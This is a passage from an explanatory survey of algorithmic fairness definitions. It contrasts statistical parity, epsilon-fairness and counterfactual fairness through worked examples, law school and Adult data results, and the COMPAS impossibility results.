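*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) treats fairness criteria as relative to a person's causal model, so two people can disagree about how far the same criterion is met. An auditor who believed model 1 and another who believed model 2 would agree about parity but disagree about the counterfactual fairness of every outcome.

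Fawkes and Evans work out what share of people could have outcomes that depend on their group when S and Y are both binary and nothing else is recorded. People then fall into four types: those who would be approved in either group, those who would be refused in either group, those who would be approved only in group 1 and those who would be approved only in group 0. If both groups have the same approval rate, the last two types must be equally common, but the data don't determine how common. The share of people whose outcomes depend on their group could be anywhere from 0 to 100% if the approval rates are 50%, and anywhere from 0 to 20% if they are 10%.

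Counterfactual fairness towards every individual requires this share to be exactly zero. Fawkes and Evans show that, among models with discrete variables that satisfy the independence conditions implied by counterfactual fairness, only a vanishingly small fraction are counterfactually fair. This is a good reason not to infer counterfactual fairness from parity, but it doesn't make fairness improbable when there is a known reason for it, such as a lender deciding by lottery.

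### The claim that the two definitions are basically equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and statistical parity imply each other. They prove in Theorem 5 that counterfactually fair predictors satisfy parity, averaging over individuals as above. In place of ignorability, they assume that the background variables are independent of S.

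For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter conclude from their Theorem 4 that any predictor satisfying parity can be "trivially modified" to be counterfactually fair. The modification treats the predictor's output, u, as an estimate of a background variable, and defines a new predictor that outputs u. Because the original predictor satisfies parity, u is independent of S. The new predictor doesn't use S, so changing S while holding u fixed doesn't change its output.

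The lender who approved every good borrower in group 1 and picked the same number of people at random in group 0 satisfies parity. Theorem 4 treats "approved" as a trait that each applicant had all along and would have kept in the other group. This implies that a good borrower who was not picked in group 0 would also have been refused in group 1, even though the lender approved every good borrower there.

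Silva objects that u is a mathematical construct with no causal meaning. Calling a quantity a background variable doesn't stop S from affecting it. In model 2 of the coin example, the construction sets u equal to Y, but Y would change if S changed. Holding u fixed therefore ignores the effect of S on Y, which is what counterfactual fairness is about.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier result that a predictor satisfying statistical parity need not be counterfactually fair under a given causal model. Their Theorem 4 covers the case where one has only the predictor and may build any causal model. Read this way, the theorem is correct, but it shows only that the predictor is counterfactually fair under some causal model.

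### The law school experiments

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six ways of predicting first-year law school grades. They reran Kusner and colleagues' level 2 model, which infers each student's knowledge, and their level 3 model, which uses the parts of GPA and LSAT scores that race and sex don't predict. Two simple methods adjusted predictions within each of the four groups formed by combining race and sex. One standardised them using the group's mean and standard deviation, and the other matched ranks.

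The p-values below come from a test of whether the groups' predictions have the same distribution. A low value is evidence against parity.

| Predictor | p-value for parity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All features, with race and sex | below 0.001 | 0.881 |
| GPA and LSAT only | below 0.001 | 0.933 |
| Level 2 | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Level 3 | below 0.001 | 0.908 |
| Standardised within groups | 0.983 | 0.919 |
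| Matched by rank within groups | 0.998 | 0.921 |

The level 2 result agrees with Theorem 5. Level 3 violates statistical parity because its inputs still differ between groups, especially the LSAT remainders, which are what is left of each score after subtracting the score predicted for that person's group. The subtraction removes differences in the average, but the remainders can still be distributed differently. The test is therefore evidence against the assumption that these remainders are background variables independent of race and sex. It doesn't refute the claim that counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity.

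The simple methods satisfied parity with less error than level 2. But the experiment can't show that these methods are counterfactually fair, because Rosenblatt and Witter rely on Theorem 4 for that claim.

Rosenblatt and Witter also looked at how each method ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men. The simple methods kept the order given by the model with all features, while levels 2 and 3 changed it a lot. They consider a stable order more trustworthy. Silva replies that large changes should be expected, because first-year grades are hard to predict from these data. Even an ordinary regression ranks small samples of students in quite a different order from their actual grades.

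### Two potential scores for each person

Silva gives a counterexample to the converse that uses continuous scores. Each person has two potential scores, X_0 and X_1, of which the data show only one. Suppose the pair follows a joint normal distribution with means μ_0 and μ_1, standard deviations σ_0 and σ_1, and correlation ρ, and that ignorability holds. The predictor standardises each score within the person's group:

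Ŷ = (X − μ_S) / σ_S.

Ŷ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the same bell curve, so it satisfies parity.

A person in group 0 whose standardised score is z receives a prediction of exactly z. Had they belonged to group 1, their standardised score would have followed a normal distribution with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². Counterfactual fairness requires the two to match for everyone, which happens only if ρ = 1.

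With the made-up SAT scores used earlier, men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50, and women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100. A man who scored 500 has a prediction of 2. His prediction as a woman depends on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Average score as a woman | Average prediction as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 650 | 1 |
| 0 | 550 | 0 |
| −1 | 350 | −2 |

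The recorded scores are the same in every row because nobody has both a score as a man and a score as a woman. Randomly assigning sex, if that were possible, would reveal the two means and standard deviations but not ρ.

### If people would keep their rank

In the first row of the table, the man is two standard deviations above the mean as either sex, so his rank is the same. This assumption also makes within-group rank repair counterfactually fair. With F_s(x) again standing for the share of group s with scores up to x, and no ties, people keep their rank if, for every person,

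F_0(X_0) = F_1(X_1).

The person's repaired score, taken from the common distribution A, is F_A⁻¹(F_0(X_0)) in group 0 and F_A⁻¹(F_1(X_1)) in group 1. Under the assumption, these are equal, so changing S doesn't change the repaired score or any prediction based on it alone. Conversely, if someone's rank would change, so would their repaired score. For example, a man who scored 500 but would have scored 650 as a woman has a repaired score of 625, but his repaired score as a woman would have been 550.

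*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends rank to several features at once and gives conditions under which a change in the causes preserves people's order. With a single score, people keep their rank whenever the score depends on S and one background variable and rises with that variable in both groups. Kusner and colleagues' red-car model, X = U + 2S, meets this condition because X rises with U in both groups, and a given change in S shifts everyone's score by the same amount.

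The assumption is convenient but often hard to believe. Suppose two men have the same SAT score, but one grew up near an excellent girls' school and the other near a poor one. If they kept their rank, they would also have had equal scores as women, even though one would have had a better school nearby.

Rosenblatt and Witter are right that, under the usual assumption about background variables, a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy parity, and Silva accepts this direction for the basic definition. A claim of counterfactual fairness under that assumption can therefore be tested by checking parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's simple rank method would be counterfactually fair if people's predicted grades kept their rank. But that condition is a further causal assumption, and Silva is right that parity can't establish it. Theorem 4 shows that a claim of counterfactual fairness means little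 if the person making it may invent the causal model afterwards.

### Parity among people with the same ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses a version of counterfactual fairness that requires parity among people with the same value of a background variable V, such as ability. If V is independent of S, this implies overall parity, since distributions that are equal at each value of V average out to equal distributions overall. Again, overall parity does not imply parity at each value of V.

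The paper demonstrates this with synthetic data in which ability, V, lies between 0 and 1, and a score is V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other. Someone with V = 0.9 would be near the top of the first group but near the bottom of the second. Matching ranks between the groups gives overall parity, but it pairs the most able people in one group with the least able in the other.

The paper's method matches ranks only among people with similar values of V. On the synthetic data, both this method and one that enforces only overall parity removed the overall gap. Among people with the same V, the paper's method also removed the gap, but the parity method left a quarter of it. The parity method was more accurate, as expected, because its requirement is weaker.

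For the law school data, the researchers compared Black and white students. They had to estimate V, once with Kusner and colleagues' level 2 model and once with a neural network. All figures are relative to the unadjusted model, which scores 1 on each measure. The gaps are squared distances between the groups' distributions of predictions.

| Estimate of V | Method | Error | Gap at the same V | Overall gap |
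|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 model | Overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Level 2 model | Parity at each V | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Neural network | Overall parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Neural network | Parity at each V | 1.002 | 0.2 | 0.769 |

With the neural network's estimate, enforcing overall parity made the gap among students with the same V more than 16 times larger. Enforcing parity at each V left 77% of the overall gap. If V were independent of race, exact parity at each V would have removed the overall gap. The gap probably remained because the estimated ability differed between Black and white students. The paper warns that bias can persist if the estimate still depends on S, because the method then treats part of the difference between the groups as a difference in ability.

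## Which combinations of the three definitions one dataset can satisfy

Each definition can hold or fail, which gives eight combinations. Comparing the definitions requires applying all three to the recorded data, with parity and counterfactual fairness applied to the outcome Y and epsilon-fairness to the features X. Epsilon-fairness comes in degrees, so a "yes" below means the highest degree, where X is independent of S and no classifier can predict S from X with a BER below 1/2.

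Under ignorability, counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity, as proved earlier. This rules out two of the eight combinations, those with counterfactual fairness but not parity. The other six are possible.

| Parity | Epsilon-fairness | Counterfactual fairness | Example | Possible under ignorability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Unrelated | yes |
| yes | yes | no | Mismatch | yes |
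| yes | no | yes | Red Car | yes |
| yes | no | no | Mismatch with a copy of S | yes |
| no | yes | no | Noise | yes |
| no | no | no | Biased | yes |
| no | yes | yes | Hidden cause of S and Y | no |
| no | no | yes | Hidden cause of S, X and Y | no |

### Six datasets of four people

Let S and the background variable U be fair coins, with one person for each combination of their values. Since U is independent of S, ignorability holds in all six datasets below. Each cell gives a person's X, then their Y.

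| Dataset | Equations | S = 0, U = 0 | S = 0, U = 1 | S = 1, U = 0 | S = 1, U = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | X = U; Y = U | 0; 0 | 1; 1 | 0; 0 | 1; 1 |
| Mismatch | X = U; Y = 1 if X ≠ S | 0; 0 | 1; 1 | 0; 1 | 1; 0 |
| Red Car | X = U + 2S; Y = U | 0; 0 | 1; 1 | 2; 0 | 3; 1 |
| Mismatch with a copy of S | X = (U, S); Y = 1 if U ≠ S | (0, 0); 0 | (1, 0); 1 | (0, 1); 1 | (1, 1); 0 |
| Noise | X = U; Y = S | 0; 0 | 1; 0 | 0; 1 | 1; 1 |
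| Biased | X = U + 2S; Y = 1 if U or S is 1 | 0; 0 | 1; 1 | 2; 1 | 3; 1 |

In Unrelated, S affects nothing. In each group of two people, one has X = 1 and one has the favourable outcome. Changing anyone's group would change neither their X nor their outcome, so all three definitions hold.

In Mismatch, the favourable outcome goes to the person with X = 1 in group 0 and to the person with X = 0 in group 1. Both groups have a favourable-outcome rate of 50%, and X = 1 is equally common in both, so parity and epsilon-fairness hold. But a person's group, S, doesn't affect X, so changing it would leave X the same and reverse the outcome for all four people, which violates counterfactual fairness.

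In the Red Car data, U is a coin flip instead of the normally distributed variable in the insurer example. Y depends only on U, so both groups have the same rate of positive outcomes, and changing a person's group would not change their outcome. The data therefore satisfy statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. But X is at least 2 for everyone in group 1 and at most 1 for everyone in group 0, so a classifier can predict group from X with a balanced error rate (BER) of 0, and the data are not epsilon-fair for any positive epsilon.

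An example by Bhadane and colleagues belongs to the same combination. They constructed it to show that equal admission rates within departments can hide a direct effect of sex. In one version, 90% of men apply to one department and 90% of women to the other, so department predicts sex with a BER of 0.10. Admission depends on a coin flip and on whether the applicant chose the usual department for their sex. Changing only an applicant's sex would reverse the decision. But if the choice of department also responds to sex, as counterfactual fairness assumes, the applicant would switch departments too, and the decision would stay the same.

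Adding a copy of S to the Mismatch features changes no outcomes, so statistical parity still holds and counterfactual fairness still fails. The extra column identifies everyone's group, so the lowest balanced error rate (BER) falls from 1/2 to 0.

In the Noise dataset, X does not help predict S, but everyone in group 1 has the favourable outcome and nobody in group 0 does. The parity gap is 100 points, and changing anyone's group would reverse their outcome.

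The Biased data follow an example from Kusner and colleagues in which a university wants to predict its students' success after graduation. Talent (U) and discrimination by gender (S) both affect academic records and success. In the table, group 0 succeeds only with talent, while everyone in group 1 succeeds, so the success rates are 50% and 100%. X again identifies the group. The two people without talent would have had different outcomes in the other group.

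Real datasets often resemble this last case. In the Adult income data, Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.199 between men and women, and a simple classifier guessed sex from the other columns with a BER of 0.154. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) attributes about 16 points of a 19-point gap in these data to a direct effect of sex, under its causal assumptions. The failures of statistical parity and epsilon-fairness can be measured, but the failure of counterfactual fairness depends on the causal model, and how people were selected into Adult gives reason to doubt the usual models.

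The results for the small datasets depend on the model too. The four Mismatch records would also arise if Y = U and X = 1 whenever U ≠ S. For instance, X could be the answer to a question that the two groups interpret in opposite ways. Changing someone's group would then change their answer but not their outcome, so the same four records would satisfy all three definitions.

### Parity through exact balance

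Mismatch satisfies statistical parity only because exactly as many people gain from belonging to group 1 as lose from it. If 60% of each group had X = 1 instead of 50%, the favourable rate would be 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1.

Researchers often assume faithfulness, which means that effects don't cancel out exactly. Suppose both faithfulness and ignorability hold. If Y is independent of S, then S can't affect Y through any chain of causes, so the outcomes are counterfactually fair. A dataset therefore satisfies both parity and counterfactual fairness or neither, which rules out the two Mismatch datasets and leaves four combinations.

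In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) show that counterfactual fairness and statistical parity are equivalent for predictors in some causal settings. In one such setting, race affects which crimes the police report and courts prosecute, but not who commits them. A predictor of recorded crime is then counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies statistical parity. They assume faithfulness and that nothing causes both race and the other variables.

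Faithfulness is plausible when nobody is trying to balance the effects. But Fawkes and colleagues note that some effects exist to offset others, for example in policy decisions. A lender with a quota might choose whom to approve so that the two approval rates are equal, and many repairs change a dataset to equalize its rates. Parity in such data is weak evidence of counterfactual fairness, because someone produced the balance on purpose.

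### A hidden cause of group and outcome

The two combinations that ignorability excludes become possible if a hidden variable H affects both S and Y. Let H be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let S = H and Y = H. Changing a person's group would not change H, so it would not change Y either, and the outcomes are counterfactually fair. But the dataset violates statistical parity, because everyone in group 1 has the favourable outcome and nobody in group 0 does.

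If X is an independent coin flip, epsilon-fairness also holds, and parity is the only definition that fails. If X = H, the features reveal everyone's group, and only counterfactual fairness holds. The link between H and S need not be perfect. If S matched H for three quarters of the people in each group, the favourable rates would still differ, at 75% and 25%.

If X is a coin flip, the records are the same as in Noise, where Y = S. A file with these records is counterfactually unfair to everyone if S causes Y, but to nobody if H causes both S and Y. Someone might still object to the second file if H is the mother's race, which Kusner and colleagues would usually expect people to protect along with the child's. If H counted as sensitive, the file would fail, because changing H would change the outcome.

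A hidden cause has this effect only if it also influences S. Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness still implies parity when a hidden cause affects X and Y but not S. In the Berkeley data, such a cause could be a technical skill that influences both which department people apply to and whether they get in.

Plečko and Bareinboim's survey, *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), separates a parity gap into a causal part and a spurious part. The causal part is the difference between the favourable rate if everyone belonged to group 1 and the rate if everyone belonged to group 0. The spurious part is the rest. All 100 points of the gap are causal in Noise and spurious in the hidden-cause version of the same records.

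The two parts can also cancel. If belonging to group 1 raised the rate by 10 points and a hidden cause lowered it by 10, parity would hold even though S affects the outcome. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes a stricter condition that would detect this. The condition splits the gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts and requires each to be zero unless a business necessity justifies it. Because it still uses averages, it would not detect the unfairness in Mismatch, where half the people gain and half lose.

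### Joint and pairwise independence

Parity concerns Y alone and epsilon-fairness concerns X alone. Joint independence is stronger than both combined, because it requires that the pair (X, Y) carry no information about S. The probability of any pair is

P(x, y | s) = P(x | s) × P(y | x, s).

Since P(x, y | s) = P(x | s) P(y | x, s), X and Y are jointly independent of S exactly when neither factor on the right depends on s. For the first factor, this means X ⊥ S, which is full epsilon-fairness. For the second, it means Y ⊥ S | X, so the groups have equal outcome rates at every value of the features. Joint independence also implies statistical parity, because summing P(x, y | s) over all x gives P(y | s), which then doesn't depend on s.

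The converse fails in Mismatch. Among people with X = 0, the favourable rate is 0% in group 0 and 100% in group 1, so the second factor depends on s. X and Y are each independent of the group, but together they determine it: people with X = Y are in group 0 and the others are in group 1. If an auditor lets the classifier use Y as well as X, as Gambs does, the lowest BER is 1/2 exactly when joint independence holds, and in Mismatch it is 0.

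The FairGAN method of Xu, Zhang and colleagues aims to make X and Y jointly independent of S. One of its networks generates records, and another is trained to predict S from each record's features and outcome together. The paper also describes the goal as two separate conditions, X ⊥ S and Y ⊥ S, which Mismatch would satisfy. A network given only the features or only the outcome could not detect any dependence on S in the Mismatch data.

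The same difference arises within X when there are several features. In a simulation by Johndrow and Lum, adjusting each feature separately for S brought the two groups' predictions closer together, but one group's predictions still had a much longer upper tail. Adjusting the features jointly made the two distributions nearly the same.

When there are several sensitive attributes, a model's output might be unrelated to sex and to ethnicity separately but depend on their combination. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) measures this with a correction term for joint dependence. In its numerical example, two variables together determine a third, and the correction term detects the connection that the pairwise measures miss.

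Joint independence doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. The earlier coin example has joint independence under both causal models, but in one of them changing a person's group would reverse their outcome. Satisfying all three definitions doesn't guarantee joint independence either. The Mismatch records satisfy all three under their second causal model but lack joint independence.

### The gap that the features can explain

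Suppose Y depends on S only through X, in the sense that Y ⊥ S | X. Write a(x) for the favourable rate among people with features x, which is then the same in both groups. The parity gap is

gap = Σ [P(x | S = 1) − P(x | S = 0)] × a(x),

where the sum runs over all values of x. Each a(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest if a(x) is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total variation distance between the groups' features, which is 1 − 2 × (lowest BER). So

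gap ≤ 1 − 2 × (lowest BER).

This is the limit found earlier for predictors that use only X, applied to recorded outcomes. Applying it to outcomes requires the extra assumption Y ⊥ S | X, because a past lender may have used information that isn't in the file. *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (Farokhi, 2021) proves a similar bound on disparate impact.

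In the lending file, the bracket is 0.8 for the north and −0.8 for the south. The lender approved 80% of applicants in the north and 30% in the south, so the gap is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, half the limit of 0.80.

If the gap is above the limit, Y depends on S in a way that X doesn't explain. Suppose 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0 live in the north. The lowest BER is 0.45, so postcode can explain at most 10 points of a gap in approval rates. If the lender approved 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, at least 10 of the 20 points need another explanation.

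These 10 points must appear as differences within postcodes. Write a₁(x) and a₀(x) for the two groups' favourable rates at x. In general,

gap = Σ [P(x | S = 1) − P(x | S = 0)] × a₁(x) + Σ P(x | S = 0) × [a₁(x) − a₀(x)].

The first sum still can't exceed the limit, so the second sum must make up the rest. The second sum is the average difference within postcodes, weighted by where group 0 lives. If there are no hidden causes, it is also the natural direct effect, which is the average change if members of group 0 kept their postcodes but the lender treated them as members of group 1.

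A gap below the limit does not prove that the groups have similar outcome rates at each value of X, because opposite differences can cancel out. In Mismatch, the gap is zero, but the rates differ by 100 percentage points at each value of X, in opposite directions. Bhadane and colleagues make the same point about the natural direct effect, which can be zero when one department favours men and another favours women.

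The limit is also often too loose to be useful. Berkeley's departments A and B received about 51% of the men's applications to the six largest departments and 7% of the women's. The choice of department could therefore account for a gap in admission rates of up to 44 points, but the actual gap was about 14.

Comparing rates at each value of X can reveal dependence that using the limit alone would miss. Bhadane and colleagues also discuss 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, which awarded a distinction to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. Academic field could explain this 2.9-point gap unless men and women were spread almost identically across fields. But the gap persisted within fields. If nothing else influenced both field and distinction, this would imply a direct effect of sex. Bhadane and colleagues allow for hidden causes of both, and conclude that data on sex, field and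 distinction can't settle whether there was a direct effect.

A gap above the limit doesn't prove a direct effect either. Suppose X = 1 if U ≠ S, and Y = 1 if X ≠ U. S then affects Y only through X. Y equals S in all four combinations of U and S, so the gap is 100 points, but X is independent of S, so the limit is 0. The records are the same as in Noise. Because the hidden variable U affects both X and Y, Y and S are dependent among people with the same X.

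In practice, an auditor who relies on a weak classifier will underestimate the limit, and could wrongly conclude that the features can't explain a gap. For the Adult data, the BER of 0.154 that Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured gives a limit of about 69 points, far above the gap of 20. After FairGAN, the BER of 0.386 gives a limit of about 23 points, also above the gap of 4. A better classifier would only raise these limits, so neither comparison is evidence of dependence that the features couldn't explain.

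### Repairing the features alone

When X is fully independent of S, the limit is zero, so the features can't explain any parity gap that remains. If a repair changes only the features and succeeds completely, the data become epsilon-fair but the parity gap stays the same. This applies to the repair by Feldman and colleagues, which deliberately leaves the recorded outcomes alone so that models can still learn to predict them.

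The lending file can illustrate this. Suppose a repair moves 40 randomly chosen northerners in group 1 to the south and 40 randomly chosen southerners in group 0 to the north. Half of each group then lives in each postcode. If the people who move have the same approval rate as the postcode they came from, the file changes as follows:

| Group | Postcode | Approved before repair | Approved after repair |
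|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | north | 72 of 90 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| S = 1 | south | 3 of 10 (30%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| S = 0 | north | 8 of 10 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| S = 0 | south | 27 of 90 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

The totals are still 75 and 35. Before the repair, the two groups had equal approval rates within each postcode, but now the rates differ by 40 points in both postcodes. Because the repair removed the information about S from the postcodes, postcode no longer explains any of the gap.

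Feldman and colleagues first define disparate impact by the recorded outcomes, and the repaired file still has it by that definition, since 35/75 is only 0.47. Their certificate instead covers predictors that use the features. Del Barrio and colleagues explain that every classifier that uses only fully repaired features satisfies parity. The file's recorded outcomes can therefore violate parity even though every such classifier satisfies it.

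This guarantee depends on keeping S out of the model. Suppose a model uses both postcode and S and approves anyone whose combination of the two had an approval rate above one half. Trained on the original file, it would approve everyone in the north and nobody in the south, which leaves a gap of 80 points between groups 1 and 0. Trained on the repaired file, it would approve everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, a gap of 100 points.

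Restoring parity as well requires changing some outcomes. Turning 20 approvals in group 1 into refusals and 20 refusals in group 0 into approvals gives both groups an approval rate of 55%. If all 40 changes are in the north, the rates there become 40% for group 1 and 80% for group 0, while in the south they stay at 70% for group 1 and 30% for group 0. Parity and epsilon-fairness then hold, but joint independence fails, much as in Mismatch.

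Changing ten outcomes in each combination of group and postcode avoids this. Both groups then have a rate of 60% in the north and 50% in the south, so joint independence holds. The new outcomes may still not be counterfactually fair, because the repair treats people differently according to their group. Someone in group 0 whose refusal became an approval might still have been refused if they had been in group 1.

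## What unequal outcome rates rule out for predictors

A dataset that satisfies statistical parity has equal base rates across groups. When base rates differ, a predictor trained on the data can't meet certain reasonable-sounding fairness conditions at the same time unless it is perfect or useless.

The problem became well known through a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that high-risk defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both patterns in the data and showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score with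 the second pattern must have unequal error rates.

### Error rates and precision

ProPublica's complaint was about equalised odds, which requires a predictor to have the same error rates in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 0 this compares false-positive rates, the share of people with Y = 0 whom the predictor wrongly selects. For y = 1 it compares true-positive rates. The miss rate is one minus the true-positive rate.

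Northpointe's defence was predictive parity, which requires equal precision. Precision is the share of selected people who turn out to have Y = 1:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = 0).

Calibration is the corresponding condition for scores. It requires, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have Y = 1. Some papers, including Chouldechova's, require only that this share be the same in both groups.

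These quantities are linked. In a group with base rate p, a predictor correctly selects a share p × (1 − miss rate) of the group and wrongly selects a share (1 − p) × (false-positive rate). The ratio of wrong to correct selections is (1 − precision)/precision. Solving for the false-positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

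If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each group, and its predictor has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, approved | 350 | 210 |
| Applicants who would default | 500 | 700 |
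| Of these, approved | 150 | 90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.13 |

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended (Y = 1, here the unfavourable outcome). If precision and miss rates were equal across the two groups, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also missed fewer of the black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova calculates that equalising the false-positive rates at the same precision would mean missing about 70% of black defendants who reoffended.

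The disparity can still cause harm even though the identity explains it. If courts punish defendants rated high-risk more severely, people who would not have reoffended get harsher sentences on average in the group with the higher base rate than in the other group.

The one exception is a predictor that never selects anyone wrongly. Its precision is 1 and its false-positive rate is 0 in both groups, so its miss rates can also be equal, whatever the base rates. If refused applicants must also be equally likely to repay in both groups, only a perfect predictor qualifies.

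### Two exceptions for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They ask for three things:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with Y = 1 have the same average score in both groups.
- People with Y = 0 have the same average score in both groups.

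All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Let a be the average score of people with Y = 0 and b the average score of people with Y = 1. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)a + pb = p, which rearranges to

a = p/(1 − p) × (1 − b).

The other two conditions require a and b to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, a must equal both 1 − b and 0.43 × (1 − b). This is possible only if b = 1 and a = 0, so everyone's score matches their outcome exactly.

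When base rates are equal, both groups give the same equation, and a score that assigns everyone the base rate meets all three conditions. A more useful score may not meet them. For example, if a test is informative about group 1 but pure noise for group 0, a calibrated score based on it will separate good borrowers from bad ones only in group 1.

Parity for the predictor conflicts with these conditions as well. A group's approval rate is p × (true-positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false-positive rate). Under equalised odds, the two groups' approval rates therefore differ by

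(p₁ − p₀) × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

If base rates differ between groups, a predictor can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only by approving good and bad applicants equally often. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the example of a bank where a third of older applicants and a tenth of younger ones repay. A classifier that approves 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group satisfies both conditions, but so does approving 30% of applicants at random. Bargh and colleagues urge regulators to check base rates before relying on parity.

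Calibration and parity are incompatible when base rates differ, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, while parity requires the average scores to be the same. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) combines these results to show that, when base rates differ, no imperfect score that carries any information about Y can satisfy more than one of parity, equalised odds and calibration.

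### Equal labels in an unequal world

Reweighing and relabelling remove the conflict by giving a dataset equal base rates, as long as one measures the predictor against the repaired labels.

Suppose someone relabels the lender's 2,000 applicants so that 400 in each group count as repayers. This turns 100 repayers in group 1 into defaulters and 100 defaulters in group 0 into repayers. A model that perfectly learns the new labels satisfies parity, equalised odds and predictive parity on the relabelled data. But it refuses 100 of the 500 people in group 1 who would actually repay, while approving everyone in group 0 who would. A quarter of the people it approves in group 0 would default, so its precision there is 75%, compared with 100% in group 1.

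The conclusion changes if the original labels were wrong. Chouldechova notes that the COMPAS data record new arrests rather than new crimes, and that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest figures then available. If the police catch offenders in one group more often, the recorded base rates could differ even if the true ones don't. Relabelling might then make the dataset more accurate, provided it changes the right people's labels. The records alone can't show whether the labels are wrong in this way.

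Evidence from outside the dataset can reveal remaining disparities. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but they still found a disparity of about 10% using data from an audit study, an experiment that compares how employers treat similar applicants from different groups.

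Base rates can also change in response to the predictor. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, point out that work on fair algorithms usually takes people's qualifications as fixed, while economic theories of discrimination often treat them as investments. People who expect an employer to turn them down have less reason to train. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a standard, and a designer who chooses both the classifier and the rewards. The designer can sometimes make the base rates equal, which allows equal error rates and equal precision at the same time. But if compliance is generally harder for one group, the designer has to give the groups different rewards, which replaces unequal errors with unequal rewards.

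### The errors that parity requires

If a predictor must satisfy parity despite unequal base rates, it has to make some mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, work out the minimum. Let p₁ and p₀ be the base rates, with p₁ the larger, and let e₁ and e₀ be the predictor's error rates in the two groups. A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only because of people whose prediction is wrong, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. Under parity both groups have the same approval rate q, and therefore

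p₁ − p₀ = (p₁ − q) + (q − p₀) ≤ e₁ + e₀.

The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. The relabelling example reaches this minimum because the model misclassifies 10% of each group and the base rates differ by 20 points.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.199 between men's and women's outcome rates in the Adult income records. Any predictor that satisfies parity on these records must have error rates for men and women that add up to at least 0.199, so the error rate for at least one sex must be about 10% or more. The bound does not depend on group size, so the overall error rate can still be low if the errors fall mainly on a small group.

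Zhao and Gordon tested this on a cleaned version of Adult, with base rates of 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained a neural network to predict income alongside an adversary that predicted sex from the network's internal features, and they varied the weight on the adversarial loss.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
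| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Errors rose as the gap fell, which fits the theory, but the bound did not force this increase. The unrestricted network's error rates already added up to 0.275, well above the minimum of 0.197 that the bound requires. Removing most of the gap lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Accuracy fell much more at the highest weight, which hardly reduced the gap any further.

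A predictor that only approximates parity can make fewer errors. If its parity gap is g, the same argument gives

e₁ + e₀ ≥ (p₁ − p₀) − g.

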